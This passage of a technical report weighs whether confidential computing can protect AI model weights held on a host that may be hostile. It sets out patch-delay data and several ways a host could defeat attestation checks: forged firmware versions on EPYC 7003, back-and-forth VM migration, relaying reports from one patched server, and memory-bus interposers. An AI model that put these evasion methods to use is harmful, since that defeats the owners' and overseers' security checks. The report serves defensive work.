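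"Disclosure to verified patching" means the number of days from public disclosure until the owner receives a genuine attestation report showing that a particular machine runs the fixed version. If a report already showed the fix on disclosure day, the figure is zero. For weights spread over 100 servers, the owner should use the longest figure for any server, because the host needs only one vulnerable machine.

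The fifth stage can come before the fourth. Suppose the verifier starts rejecting the old version 30 days after disclosure, and the host installs the fix after 80 days. From day 30, a new VM on the unpatched server can't get the decryption key. But a VM that received the key before disclosure remains exposed until day 80, unless the owner shuts it down first. A hostile host could pause the VM before the shutdown command arrives and keep the weights in the VM's memory.

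### How long server makers took

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, measured the third stage as part of a project called SGX.Fail. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers' release notes were inconsistent, so the team searched the files themselves for microcode. Of roughly 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 gave a product its first fix for a known SGX flaw. The team timed the fixes for six flaws, which became public between May 2018 and November 2020.

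They also timed how long any new microcode, whether or not it fixed a security flaw, took to spread from the first BIOS that included it to other products:

| What the team timed | Fastest manufacturer's median | Overall median | Slowest manufacturer's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of an SGX flaw to a fixed BIOS | 25 days (HP) | 52 days | 125 days (Lenovo) |
| Spread of any Intel microcode | 37 days (HP and MSI) | 61 days | 329 days (Lenovo) |
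| Spread of any AMD microcode | About 70 days (MSI) | 98 days | 1,043 days (Lenovo) |

The first row is the most relevant to a security deadline. The delays in the other two are measured from when the microcode first appears in any manufacturer's BIOS, which may be before or after disclosure. The team suspected that their method exaggerated Lenovo's AMD figure. Dell was the next slowest, at 477 days.

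Delays varied widely around the medians. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others waited many months. The true delays were probably longer, because the team counted only products with a fix they could find and assumed the rest would never get one. For comparison, van Schaik and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary software in which 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure.

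These figures are a poor forecast for a modern AI server. The six manufacturers sell desktop PCs and laptops as well as servers, and they may give large data-centre customers a fix sooner. Intel's update process has also changed. Microsoft released microcode through Windows within a week of disclosure for three of the six flaws, and within 83 days for the rest. At the time, that microcode couldn't raise the version in an attestation report, so owners still needed a BIOS update, but this is no longer true of every fix.

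Van Schaik and colleagues also could not check whether machines had installed the updates, because they had no way to read BIOS versions remotely. They could only guess that many machines never received the updates.

### What happened at the Secret Network

The Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. Every server in the network held a copy of the same master key in its enclave. An attacker who extracted the key from one server could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. A weight owner who sends the same decryption key to many servers takes a similar risk.

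In August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposes enclave data on some Intel processors. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Event | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel | 247 days before |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team confirms that it affects the Secret Network and tells the developers | 53 |
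| 4 October 2022 | The developers stop new nodes from joining | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | They readmit processors without the flaw | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel starts rejecting unpatched machines on some platforms | 112 |
| January 2023 | Intel extends this to popular servers and desktops | At least 145 |

Intel originally planned to start rejecting unpatched machines on 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. It brought the date forward after the SGX.Fail team reported its findings.

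The team bought an HPE server with an affected Xeon processor and registered it as a node, which anyone could do. Two months after disclosure, Intel's attestation service still rated the machine as trusted. The network sent it the master key, which the enclave encrypted and stored on disk. The researchers used the flaw to recover the key that protected this file, then decrypted the master key. To protect other users' privacy, they decrypted only their own transactions.

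Anyone who registered a vulnerable server before 4 October kept an encrypted copy of the master key and could try to decrypt it at any time afterwards. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered by then were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could also have prepared a machine without leaving a record on the blockchain. The network later moved to a new master key, which protects new transactions but not old ones.

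SGX.Fail notes that a customer who ran a node on a rented cloud server could not have carried out the attack, but an administrator at the cloud company plausibly could have. Administrators at a data centre that holds someone else's model are in the same position as the cloud company's administrator.

### PowerDVD accepted unpatched machines indefinitely

The other case in SGX.Fail was PowerDVD, CyberLink's program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. CyberLink accepted machines that Intel graded as out of date, presumably because many customers would never install a BIOS update just to watch a film.

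The researchers ran PowerDVD on a PC still vulnerable to Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018. They extracted the PC's attestation keys and used them to sign false reports about an enclave running outside SGX. The key-provisioning service accepted the reports and sent the disc keys. Van Schaik and colleagues describe how someone could then remove the encryption from a film.

CyberLink never reached the fifth stage, so better patching by most of its customers would not have helped. An attacker could buy or keep an old PC. A host with several hundred patched servers would have the same opportunity if it also had one old server that the weight owner's verifier accepted.

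### Dates for six AMD flaws

AMD and the researchers who found recent flaws in its processors have published enough dates to compare the earlier stages. The first five rows below cover the EPYC 9004. AMD's dates for Mior may not apply to every generation.

| Flaw | Private report | First fix, or part of one | BIOS package for server makers | Disclosure | BIOS package compared with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
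| Microcode-signature flaw | September 2024 | 16 December 2024 | 16 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 49 days before |
| RMPocalypse | 3 February 2025 | 27 June 2025 (firmware) | 15 December 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 63 days after |
| StackWarp | Not in AMD's bulletin | 14 July 2025 (microcode) | 15 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 31 days before |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 120 days before |
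| Staleus | September 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 176 days before |
| Mior | Not in the news report | 12 August 2026 (firmware) | Planned for December 2026 | Week of 13 November 2026 | After |

The reporting dates come from SecurityWeek for the microcode-signature flaw, Schlüter and Shinde for RMPocalypse, Tom's Hardware for Fabricked, and XCA for Staleus. Most of the other dates come from AMD's bulletins, including *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, which covers Staleus, and from its bulletin index, *Security is a Priority*. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives the dates for Mior.

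AMD kept most of these flaws secret for a long time. RMPocalypse became public 252 days after it was privately reported, Fabricked after about eight months, and Staleus after about nine. For Fabricked, AMD spent roughly the first half of that time producing a fix for the EPYC 9004 and the second half waiting for others to deploy it.

One BIOS package fixes four of the flaws: RMPocalypse, StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus. AMD sent it to server makers on 15 December 2025, when only RMPocalypse was public. A host that installed it promptly because of RMPocalypse also fixed the other three before anyone outside the embargo knew about them. If a host postponed the update, all four flaws stayed open, but its tenants could have complained only about RMPocalypse.

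The dates also depend on the processor. For RMPocalypse, the BIOS package for the EPYC 9005 was ready 105 days before disclosure and the one for the EPYC 7003 39 days before, while EPYC 9004 owners had to wait another two months. An honest host with all three generations could have patched some racks and not others.

Sometimes the vendor doesn't yet know every affected processor when it discloses a flaw. When AMD disclosed the microcode-signature flaw in February 2025, it did not list the EPYC 9005 as affected. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers planned to publish further technical details in early March. AMD added the EPYC 9005 on 7 April, 63 days after the disclosure, and planned to release a BIOS package for it that month. A weight owner who relied on the original bulletin could therefore have kept releasing keys to vulnerable EPYC 9005 servers for two months.

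### From AMD's package to the host's server

Server makers could not begin their own work before AMD's release dates. A company that assembles servers from other manufacturers' parts may add another step. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, about RMPocalypse, explains that the company tests BIOS updates for stability before it puts them in its download area. Customers who can't wait can get the latest version from Asus or Supermicro.

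A package that AMD releases before a flaw is disclosed can still reach a host long after the disclosure. SGX.Fail reports a median delay of 98 days for AMD microcode. If a typical server maker took that long to publish the December package, the BIOS would have appeared on 23 March 2026, 67 days after StackWarp was disclosed and 22 days before Fabricked was. This is a rough illustration, because the median comes from older products and includes updates with no security purpose.

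A separate microcode or firmware release can avoid this delay. For StackWarp, AMD offers hosts a choice between new microcode and a new BIOS. Hosts that could load the microcode had 185 days to do so before disclosure. For Fabricked, AMD lists no alternative to a new BIOS on any of the three generations, so hosts had to wait for one.

It is less clear when hosts could fix RMPocalypse. Thomas-Krenn lists an SEV firmware version that contains the fix, and AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* dates that version to June 2025. But The Hacker News (2025) reported that Supermicro told customers they needed a BIOS update for affected motherboards. A host may therefore have had part of the fix in June but been unable to complete it until the following winter.

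### How an embargo helps both kinds of host

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret while the vendor and its customers prepare a fix. It can reduce the time from disclosure to verified patching to zero. A diligent host could have loaded the StackWarp microcode in the autumn of 2025, and its tenants' reports would already have shown the fixed version when AMD disclosed the flaw in January.

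According to AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability*, customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can get microcode, SEV firmware and BIOS packages through a website. A small host without an agreement may have to wait for its server maker. Even a host with access may not know which update is urgent, because AMD has not yet explained what it fixes.

A hostile host can also use the embargo to learn of flaws before its tenants do. The SEV firmware from 27 June 2025 fixed two flaws on the EPYC 9004. AMD disclosed one, RMPocalypse, 108 days after the firmware's release and the other, in the IOMMU, after 291 days. Until then, a weight owner who set minimum versions from AMD's bulletins had no reason to require that firmware. As with Intel's TDX modules, a host with early access could have found the flaws in that time by comparing releases.

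The comparison may be difficult because AMD encrypts its microcode, and a small change in a program doesn't always reveal the mistake it corrects. However, the *SKYFALL* researchers recovered decrypted microcode patches from AMD processors. A host could keep one server without the Skyfall fix and use it to read later patches, if the processor still accepted them without that fix. The host might not need to decrypt the SEV firmware, since Schlüter and Shinde based part of their analysis on its source code.

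An owner can limit this advantage by requiring the newest version soon after release, even if the vendor hasn't said what it fixes. The owner has to know about the release first, so it may need its own non-disclosure agreement with AMD. Shorter embargoes would also help an owner with a hostile host, but they would hurt customers of honest hosts that need several months to patch, because criminals would learn of each flaw while those hosts were still vulnerable. Most cloud customers probably rely on such hosts, so vendors are unlikely to shorten embargoes for a few AI developers.

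### Will AI tools make exploits faster?

Researchers often publish an exploit soon after a flaw is disclosed, so a host can get one quickly without AI. They did so for RMPocalypse and Mior, and the source code for ÆPIC Leak was public while Intel's service still trusted vulnerable machines. The host may have to adapt this code to its own servers, and an AI model could help with that, but the researchers have already done the hardest part.

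AI could make more difference during the embargo, when the host has the fix but no exploit. The host would have to find what changed between two versions, work out why it matters, and turn that into an attack. Language models can help with each step in ordinary software. Firmware is harder because much of it is encrypted and the hardware around it is poorly documented, though Skyfall weakens the protection that encryption gives. Testing an attack also requires the right server, which the host already owns.

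AI will therefore probably shorten the time from a firmware fix to a working exploit, though it is hard to say by how much. A cautious owner should assume that a capable host can develop an exploit before the flaw is disclosed. A grace period that starts at disclosure would then give the host more time than its stated length. If an owner had allowed 30 days after the disclosure of StackWarp, a hostile host could have had 215 days from the release of the microcode to study the fix and use the flaw.

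### What is known about hosts, including those abroad

Microsoft has a large security team and a close relationship with AMD, but on the day RMPocalypse was disclosed, it was still working on updates for its AMD-based confidential-computing clusters, according to SecurityWeek. It promised to tell customers if their machines would need a reboot, and considered attacks less likely in practice. Microsoft may have been waiting for AMD, since the BIOS package for the EPYC 9004 was still two months away.

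We can infer little from this about AI data centres abroad. The vendors' bulletins record when a fix leaves the vendor, and SGX.Fail tracked fixes only as far as the BIOS, so neither shows when a particular host installed one. A foreign host might be slower than Microsoft because it buys servers through a reseller or has no early access to AMD's firmware. It might also be faster if it has only a few identical servers to update.

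Outsiders can't easily find out how long machines stay vulnerable, because attestation reports normally go to a tenant's verifier. The Secret Network was unusual in recording nodes' reports on a public blockchain, which let its developers estimate the share of vulnerable machines. Hosts of AI models have no such public record to contribute to, and a host with a poor patching history has little reason to create one.

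A weight owner could collect its own data before sending any weights. It could run a small VM with no secrets on each server, request a report every day, and note when the version changes after a disclosure. A few months of this would show how long the host takes to install an ordinary update and which server makers cause delays. But a hostile host could patch promptly during the trial and stop once the weights arrive, so the data would not show what the host will do later.

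## Can a host pass the version check without being patched?

An owner can catch a host that stops patching once the weights arrive by checking the version its servers report, but only if the version number is genuine, comes from the machine that holds the weights, and is still true when the owner relies on it. Researchers have found ways to defeat each of these conditions. The owner can block several of these attacks by choosing the right settings and software. Two are harder to deal with: on one generation of AMD chips a host can forge any version number, and some physical attacks work on fully patched machines.

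### Forged versions on the EPYC 7003

Versioned keys prevent old firmware from signing as new firmware, as long as nobody learns the root secret from which the chip derives those keys. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin recovered that secret from an EPYC 7413, a model in AMD's EPYC 7003 ("Milan") family. The attack requires administrator control of the server and a way to rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware, both of which a host already has.

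The attack has two stages. In the first, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, they rolled the firmware back to an early bootloader that let them run their own code on the security processor. This stage alone gives an attacker only the secret for the old version.

The second stage, BadFuse, targets the root secret. The chip stops replaceable firmware from reading the fuses that hold this secret, but Shen and Qin found that the firmware could still write to them. They used this write access to recover the secret in two independent ways. Both permanently alter the chip, but an owner in another country has no way to inspect it.

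A host with the root secret can compute the signing key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. It can then write a report claiming any software and firmware version, and the signature will verify against AMD's certificate. Raising the minimum version doesn't help, because the host can sign with the new minimum version's key too. Patching the server afterwards doesn't help either, because the root secret stays the same for the life of the chip.

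Shen and Qin note that another team had already extracted the root secrets of AMD chips up to this generation by disturbing their voltage supply. BadFuse uses only software, so AMD can't dismiss it as a physical attack outside its threat model. Shen and Qin have also published their code.

### Does AMD's reply answer the paper?

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin from 12 May, describes the first stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. According to the bulletin, the attack is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The bulletin doesn't mention BadFuse.

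AMD replied to the BadFuse report on 29 April. It said an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary", because an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

BadFuse, as demonstrated, depends on MilanLaunchy, which fails on newer firmware, but a host can still start an EPYC 7003 with the old release. AMD's 2021 mitigation relied on versioned keys to expose such a rollback. This worked while the root secret was safe, but a host that has the secret can run the old release and sign as the new one.

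AMD's position makes more sense when the attacker isn't the host. Someone who has broken into the hypervisor but can't rewrite the flash memory can't start the attack. For the Threadripper PRO workstation chips that share the flaw, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash memory. These would protect a company from an intruder, but a hostile host could turn them off.

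AMD may not be able to repair chips it has already sold. Shen and Qin recommend protecting the fuses against writing and enforcing the integrity check that AMD designed for the secret but left switched off. Both look like changes for future chips. AMD could still have warned customers that a report from an EPYC 7003 no longer proves the firmware version to someone who distrusts the host. Its reply therefore doesn't address the paper's main finding.

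A weight owner can respond by removing the EPYC 7003 from its list of approved chips. The host can't use the stolen secret to sign as a newer model, because the secret belongs to one chip and AMD ties each chip's certificates to that chip.

The owner should also require reports signed with the chip's own key, not with a VLEK (the key AMD issues to a cloud company). AMD encrypts the VLEK for delivery using the chip's versioned key, so a host with the root secret could probably decrypt the VLEK and forge reports that are harder to trace to one chip.

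Less is known about later generations. According to Shen and Qin's comparison, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it, which stops MilanLaunchy. The researchers did not test whether firmware on those chips can write to the fuses, and AMD did not address this in its reply. If firmware can, any other way of running unauthorised code on the security processor might expose the root secret. AMD has already released fixes for one possible attack of this kind on the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004, although it requires physical access. Newer chips are therefore a better choice than the EPYC 7003, but nobody has shown that their root secrets are safe.

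### Moving the VM to a patched server

A host can also pass the check with a genuine report by briefly moving the VM to a patched server. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat describe this back-and-forth migration attack in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*. For example, if the owner requests a report every day at noon, the host can move the VM from vulnerable server A to patched server B shortly before noon and back afterwards.

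The report's launch version doesn't expose the trick, because it resets when the VM arrives at server B.

Requesting reports at random times isn't enough to prevent this, because of a related weakness that the same paper describes. The messages between a VM and the security processor are encrypted, but they aren't tied to a particular server. If the VM requests a report while running on server A, the host can hold the request, move the VM to server B, and deliver the request there. Server B's firmware accepts it and signs a report about server B, so the host doesn't have to predict when the owner will ask.

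Paradžik and colleagues found this weakness with Tamarin, a program that takes a mathematical model of a protocol and either proves that a property always holds or finds a sequence of events that breaks it. They checked 42 security properties of SEV-SNP, and Tamarin proved all but five. Those five, which the researchers had not expected to fail, did so because of the untied messages.

The researchers did not run the attacks on real hardware because open-source software did not yet fully support migrating these VMs. They believe the attacks are consistent with AMD's specification and firmware, but make no claim about how the attacks would affect deployed systems. The attacks also require a VM whose owner allowed migration.

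AMD leaves migration decisions to a migration agent, which is a confidential VM, but the specification doesn't say which migrations the agent should allow. Paradžik and colleagues want AMD to specify that policy. In their model, the agent allows a migration only if both servers have the same TCB version, and this rule blocks the back-and-forth attack.

The researchers chose an exact version match partly for simplicity, and say the practical aim is that the version never decreases. A rule that allowed moves only to newer versions would let a host move VMs off an old server before patching it. But a VM compromised on the old server could then produce a good report on the new one. An owner could avoid this by having the agent reject any server below the owner's current minimum version, and by starting a new VM whenever that minimum rises.

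Such a rule offers no protection if the host supplies a migration agent that allows every move. AMD's attestation report identifies the VM's migration agent, so the VM's owner can require one whose software they have checked.

Intel's TDX has a similar component called a migration TD. Before a VM moves, the migration TDs on both servers check the servers' security versions and attestation evidence against a migration policy. The VM takes no part in this and has no indication that it is moving. Intel's design is more specific than AMD's, but Swidowski and colleagues warn that a misconfigured policy could still let a VM move to a vulnerable host. They advise customers to keep reviewing the policy's minimum versions even after hosts have fixed the TDX migration flaw. They did not review the migration TD's own code because it wasn't considered ready.

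The simplest defence on both AMD and Intel is still to forbid migration. An owner that runs several copies of a model can usually tolerate the interruptions this causes by restarting one copy at a time.

### One patched server for show

Suppose a host runs a model on 100 servers and patches only one. With migration forbidden, each VM stays on its own server, but the host still carries all the network traffic between the VMs and the owner, so it could try to use the patched server to answer every request for a report.

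Whether this works depends on how the owner's software links a report to a network connection. Many systems use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In ordinary TLS, a server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report or uses one in place of the certificate. Research published in 2026 describes two ways attested TLS can fail, diversion and relay.

In a diversion attack, the client connects to a different server from the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's version of attested TLS and a draft internet standard. Both protocols check what software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. According to Sardar (2025), that server may be in the same data centre or a different one. One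 compromised TEE anywhere in the world could therefore endanger every connection of this kind.

A minimum-version policy limits diversion, because the server at the other end still has to report an acceptable version. An ordinary unpatched server would fail this check, but an EPYC 7003 whose host can forge reports would pass unless the owner's policy excludes that chip.

A relay attack is more useful to a host with one patched server. The client connects to an unpatched machine but accepts a report from the patched one. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used ProVerif, a tool similar to Tamarin, to test seven ways of linking a report to a TLS connection during its setup, and found that none prevented relay attacks. The resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

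In the weakest method, the owner sends a random number and the VM includes it in the report. This shows that the report is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. A vulnerable server could forward the number to the patched server and return that server's report as its own. The owner would then send the decryption key to the vulnerable server.

Putting the VM's public key in the report is better. The vulnerable server can still obtain the patched server's report but can't complete the connection without the matching private key. Sardar (2026) points out that this protection fails if anyone else can get the private key, for instance because a bug leaks it or someone supplies it to the VM from outside.

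This is a real risk for a group of servers that share one TLS key so that users see a single service. For example, 100 servers might all have passed the version check and received the shared key before a new flaw became public. The host could then patch one server and use the flaw to steal the key from another. With the stolen key and the patched server's reports, it could impersonate a patched VM.

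In their draft, the researchers argue forcefully for a rival design, in which the VM sends its report after the connection is set up. But several affected vendors have confirmed the problem. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems published security advisories, and Privasys replaced its vulnerable software in September 2026. According to Sardar and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable that month. Sardar notes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive review of Meta's system by the security company Trail of Bits had not found the flaw.

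To prevent relay, the report must depend on something only the two ends of the current connection share. A report sent after setup can depend on the secret the two sides have agreed on by then. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, TLSLatch, which keeps the ordinary certificate and attests that the server created its part of the connection's key exchange inside the protected environment.

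A weight owner has a simpler task than a public web service, because it only has to deliver one decryption key to each VM. Each VM can create its own key pair in protected memory and put the public key in its report. The owner then encrypts the decryption key so that only the matching private key can open it. If the host answers all 100 requests from the patched server, only the VM on that server can read the decryption key, so the other 99 servers can't run the model.

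This method has two conditions. The private key must never leave the VM that created it, and a VM must not pass the decryption key or the weights to another machine without first checking that machine's report in the same way. The second condition matters for large models because they may run across several servers at once.

The VM also needs good random numbers to create the key pair. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw, CVE-2025-62626, that could make an instruction return insufficiently random values while reporting success. An attestation report doesn't show how the VM generated its key, so a weak key would still look valid.

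### What repeated reports can and can't do

An attestation report describes a machine at one moment. For some flaws, though, one good report when a VM starts can be enough for as long as the VM runs. For example, if a VM that can't migrate starts on an AMD server after the host has committed an SEV firmware fix, the host can't undo the fix without destroying the VM.

Repeated reports are most useful when a new flaw becomes public. The owner raises its minimum version, asks every VM for a new report, and sees which servers are below the minimum. It can then refuse those servers any new keys or model updates, and tell their VMs to delete the weights and shut down. But if the verifier uses old collateral, its minimum will be out of date, and it will keep approving the same vulnerable machine however often it checks.

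A hostile host could block the shutdown command, or drop the owner's requests and blame a network fault, so the owner should treat a missing report as a failed one. The owner can also let each VM run for only a limited time, such as an hour. The VM deletes the weights when that time runs out, unless the verifier has approved a new report.

Time limits work well against a careless host, or one that wants to keep offering the model after losing permission. They are much weaker against a host that wants to steal the weights, because it can pause the VM before the deadline so that the code that deletes the weights never runs.

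Requesting reports more often doesn't solve this problem. Some laboratory attacks on AMD's confidential VMs took 25 milliseconds or less. If the owner requested a report every minute, a host could carry out such an attack 2,400 times between reports. The next report would show the firmware version and the software present at launch, neither of which reveals whether the host has read the VM's memory.

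Frequent reports shorten the time between a disclosure and the owner's response. They also give the owner a dated record of the versions each server reported. On Intel servers, that record may make a host look slower to patch than it was, because some runtime updates don't appear in reports straight away.

### Stealing keys from a fully patched server

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that works on fully updated servers. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's DDR5 memory modules and its motherboard to record encrypted data moving to and from memory.

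The attack exploits how current server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). An attacker who watches for these repetitions can work out some of the program's secrets.

On Intel servers, the SGX enclave that signs attestation reports keeps its key in main memory, where an attacker can extract it and forge reports, including reports for TDX. On AMD servers, the signing key stays inside the security processor. But Shen and Qin note that TEE.fail gets around ciphertext hiding, AMD's defence against attackers who study encrypted memory, so a VM's own secrets may still leak.

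No minimum version would exclude these machines, because their firmware is up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and says such attacks remain outside Intel's threat model. AMD says the same of its own threat model in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and does not plan a fix. Sakurai says a real fix would require changes to the encryption hardware, which he considers unrealistic to wait for.

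*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000, far less than the value of a leading AI model. The host also needs skilled staff and time alone with the server, but it can arrange both.

Version checks still cause some inconvenience for a host that uses this method on Intel servers. A stolen key works only for its own TCB level, so the host has to install each update that verifiers require and then extract a new key. It can repeat the attack because it still has the server and the interposer.

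### Tying reports to known machines

If physical attacks are hard to prevent, the owner can at least try to confirm that each server is in a building it trusts. Ordinary attestation reports lack this information, but several existing or proposed schemes add it:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main weakness against a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, by issuing a signing key to a cloud company | Identifies the company but not the individual machine |
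| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The owner may be the host |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that signs a certificate for the chip's identifier | Assumes the organisation won't attack its own machines |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip called a TPM | Assumes the provider protects the server physically |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, through a shared registry | Registration is costly and may require a physical visit |

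TEE Anchor is the simplest to add. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. A verifier runs the usual attestation checks, then confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches the certificate. On Intel TDX, verification with Sakurai's prototype took about 5 milliseconds longer than ordinary verification. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm processors, whereas Intel's scheme supports only Intel processors.

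Rezabek and colleagues proposed Data Center Execution Assurance and built it on Intel servers in Google's cloud. It links the VM's report to evidence from the server's TPM, which records the software that started on the machine. The researchers argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own hardware.

This assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company with many customers, but much weaker for a host whose government wants the model. Certificates signed by the host show that a server is in the host's own building, which is where the host would attack it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

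The idea is more useful if the weight owner keeps the list. Before sending any weights, the owner or an inspector it trusts could record the identifier of every processor in the data centre. The owner would then release keys only to those processors. The host could not bring in a machine from elsewhere, and the owner could demand a report from every server on the list. If one patched server answered for all 100, the owner would see the same identifier repeated.

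An owner who uses a list still needs the other defences. In a relay attack between two of the host's own servers, the report comes from a processor on the list, so the owner has to link each report to the VM that will receive the key. Migration also has to be off, because otherwise the identifier may belong to a server that the VM visited only briefly. On AMD servers, the host has to allow reports signed with the chip's own key.

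None of this stops a host from attaching an interposer to a server on the list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to addressing this. According to Sakurai, its registration methods include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority of members must approve each addition to the registry. An inspector could confirm that a server had no interposer on the day of the visit, and seals could show whether anyone had opened it since. But somebody has to return to check the seals, and in a foreign data centre the host or its government can refuse to let them in.

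## Do the same checks work for GPUs?

The checks described so far apply to a server's main processor (CPU), but a running model's weights sit mostly in the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. The confidential VM decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPUs, so the weight owner needs current GPU firmware too. NVIDIA's GPUs report their firmware and driver versions, and an owner can reject old ones. However, a GPU with outdated firmware can pass NVIDIA's standard checks, and NVIDIA doesn't explain in its guides what, if anything, stops a host from reinstalling old firmware.

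NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation, and extended it in the newer Blackwell generation. The GPU works with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of the GPU's protected memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, but Blackwell does. Either way, the GPU has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the weights' owner depends on the firmware that controls the GPU.

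NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a design for running proprietary models on customers' servers, lets the platform operator control firmware updates but does not trust the operator with the model weights, which is the same conflict as on the CPU.

### Who updates the GPU's software?

| Component | What it does | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Start-up firmware stored with the GPU | Host |
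| GSP firmware | Runs the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU | Weight owner, as part of the driver |
| GPU driver | Lets software in the VM use the GPU | Weight owner |

On an ordinary server, the host usually installs the GPU driver. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the VM, and NVIDIA (2025) tells hosts not to install one of their own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that the driver also supplies the GSP firmware, which the GPU runs only after checking NVIDIA's signature. A weight owner can therefore update part of the GPU's firmware by building a new VM image, but can't update the CPU's firmware this way.

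This matters because NVIDIA often fixes security flaws in its drivers. In May 2026 it fixed 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 for severity and could let an attacker run code or steal data. Two advisories from the security company AhnLab, *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) and *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, list these Linux versions as affected:

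| NVIDIA bulletin | Driver branch | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 535 | 535.288.01 and earlier |
| May 2026 | 580 | 580.159.03 and earlier |
| May 2026 | 595 | Earlier than 595.71.05 |

On the 595 branch, an owner can require 595.71.05. AhnLab lists 580.159.03 itself as affected, so a cautious owner on the 580 branch would require a later release. These bulletins cover NVIDIA's drivers in general, and the worst flaw requires local access. In a confidential VM, that probably means the attacker must already be running code inside it. The flaw is therefore more worrying if the model's users can run programs in the VM than if the host is the only attacker.

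The host can still obstruct a driver update. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver that work in confidential mode. If a new driver needs a newer VBIOS and the host withholds it, the owner must either keep the old driver or run an unsupported combination.

An honest host may also have trouble getting firmware. NVIDIA distributes packages for its own DGX servers through a support portal for business customers. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator of Dell GPU servers wrote that Dell had sent it to NVIDIA for advice, but it had no NVIDIA support licence. A weight owner should ask a host about its support contracts before signing with it.

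### How a verifier checks a GPU

1. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number, its driver and VBIOS versions, and up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether it has revoked any of them.
3. It downloads the reference measurements for the reported driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA signs these files and calls them Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs).
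4. It compares the measurements in the report with those in the files.

NVIDIA creates a reference integrity measurement (RIM) file for each driver and VBIOS build. Its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that each file contains a version number and a list of SHA-384 hashes. The hashes have labels such as "Measurement_0", so an owner can't tell from the file which component each one covers.

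Old firmware can pass because, in the third step, the verifier compares an old VBIOS with the reference measurements for that same version. The guide's example downloads the RIM for driver 535.104.05, which is old enough to have the flaws from January 2026. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that RIM's certificate, a GPU using this driver should still pass. Intel's verifier would label an outdated machine OutOfDate once its collateral required the fix, but NVIDIA's results have no such label.

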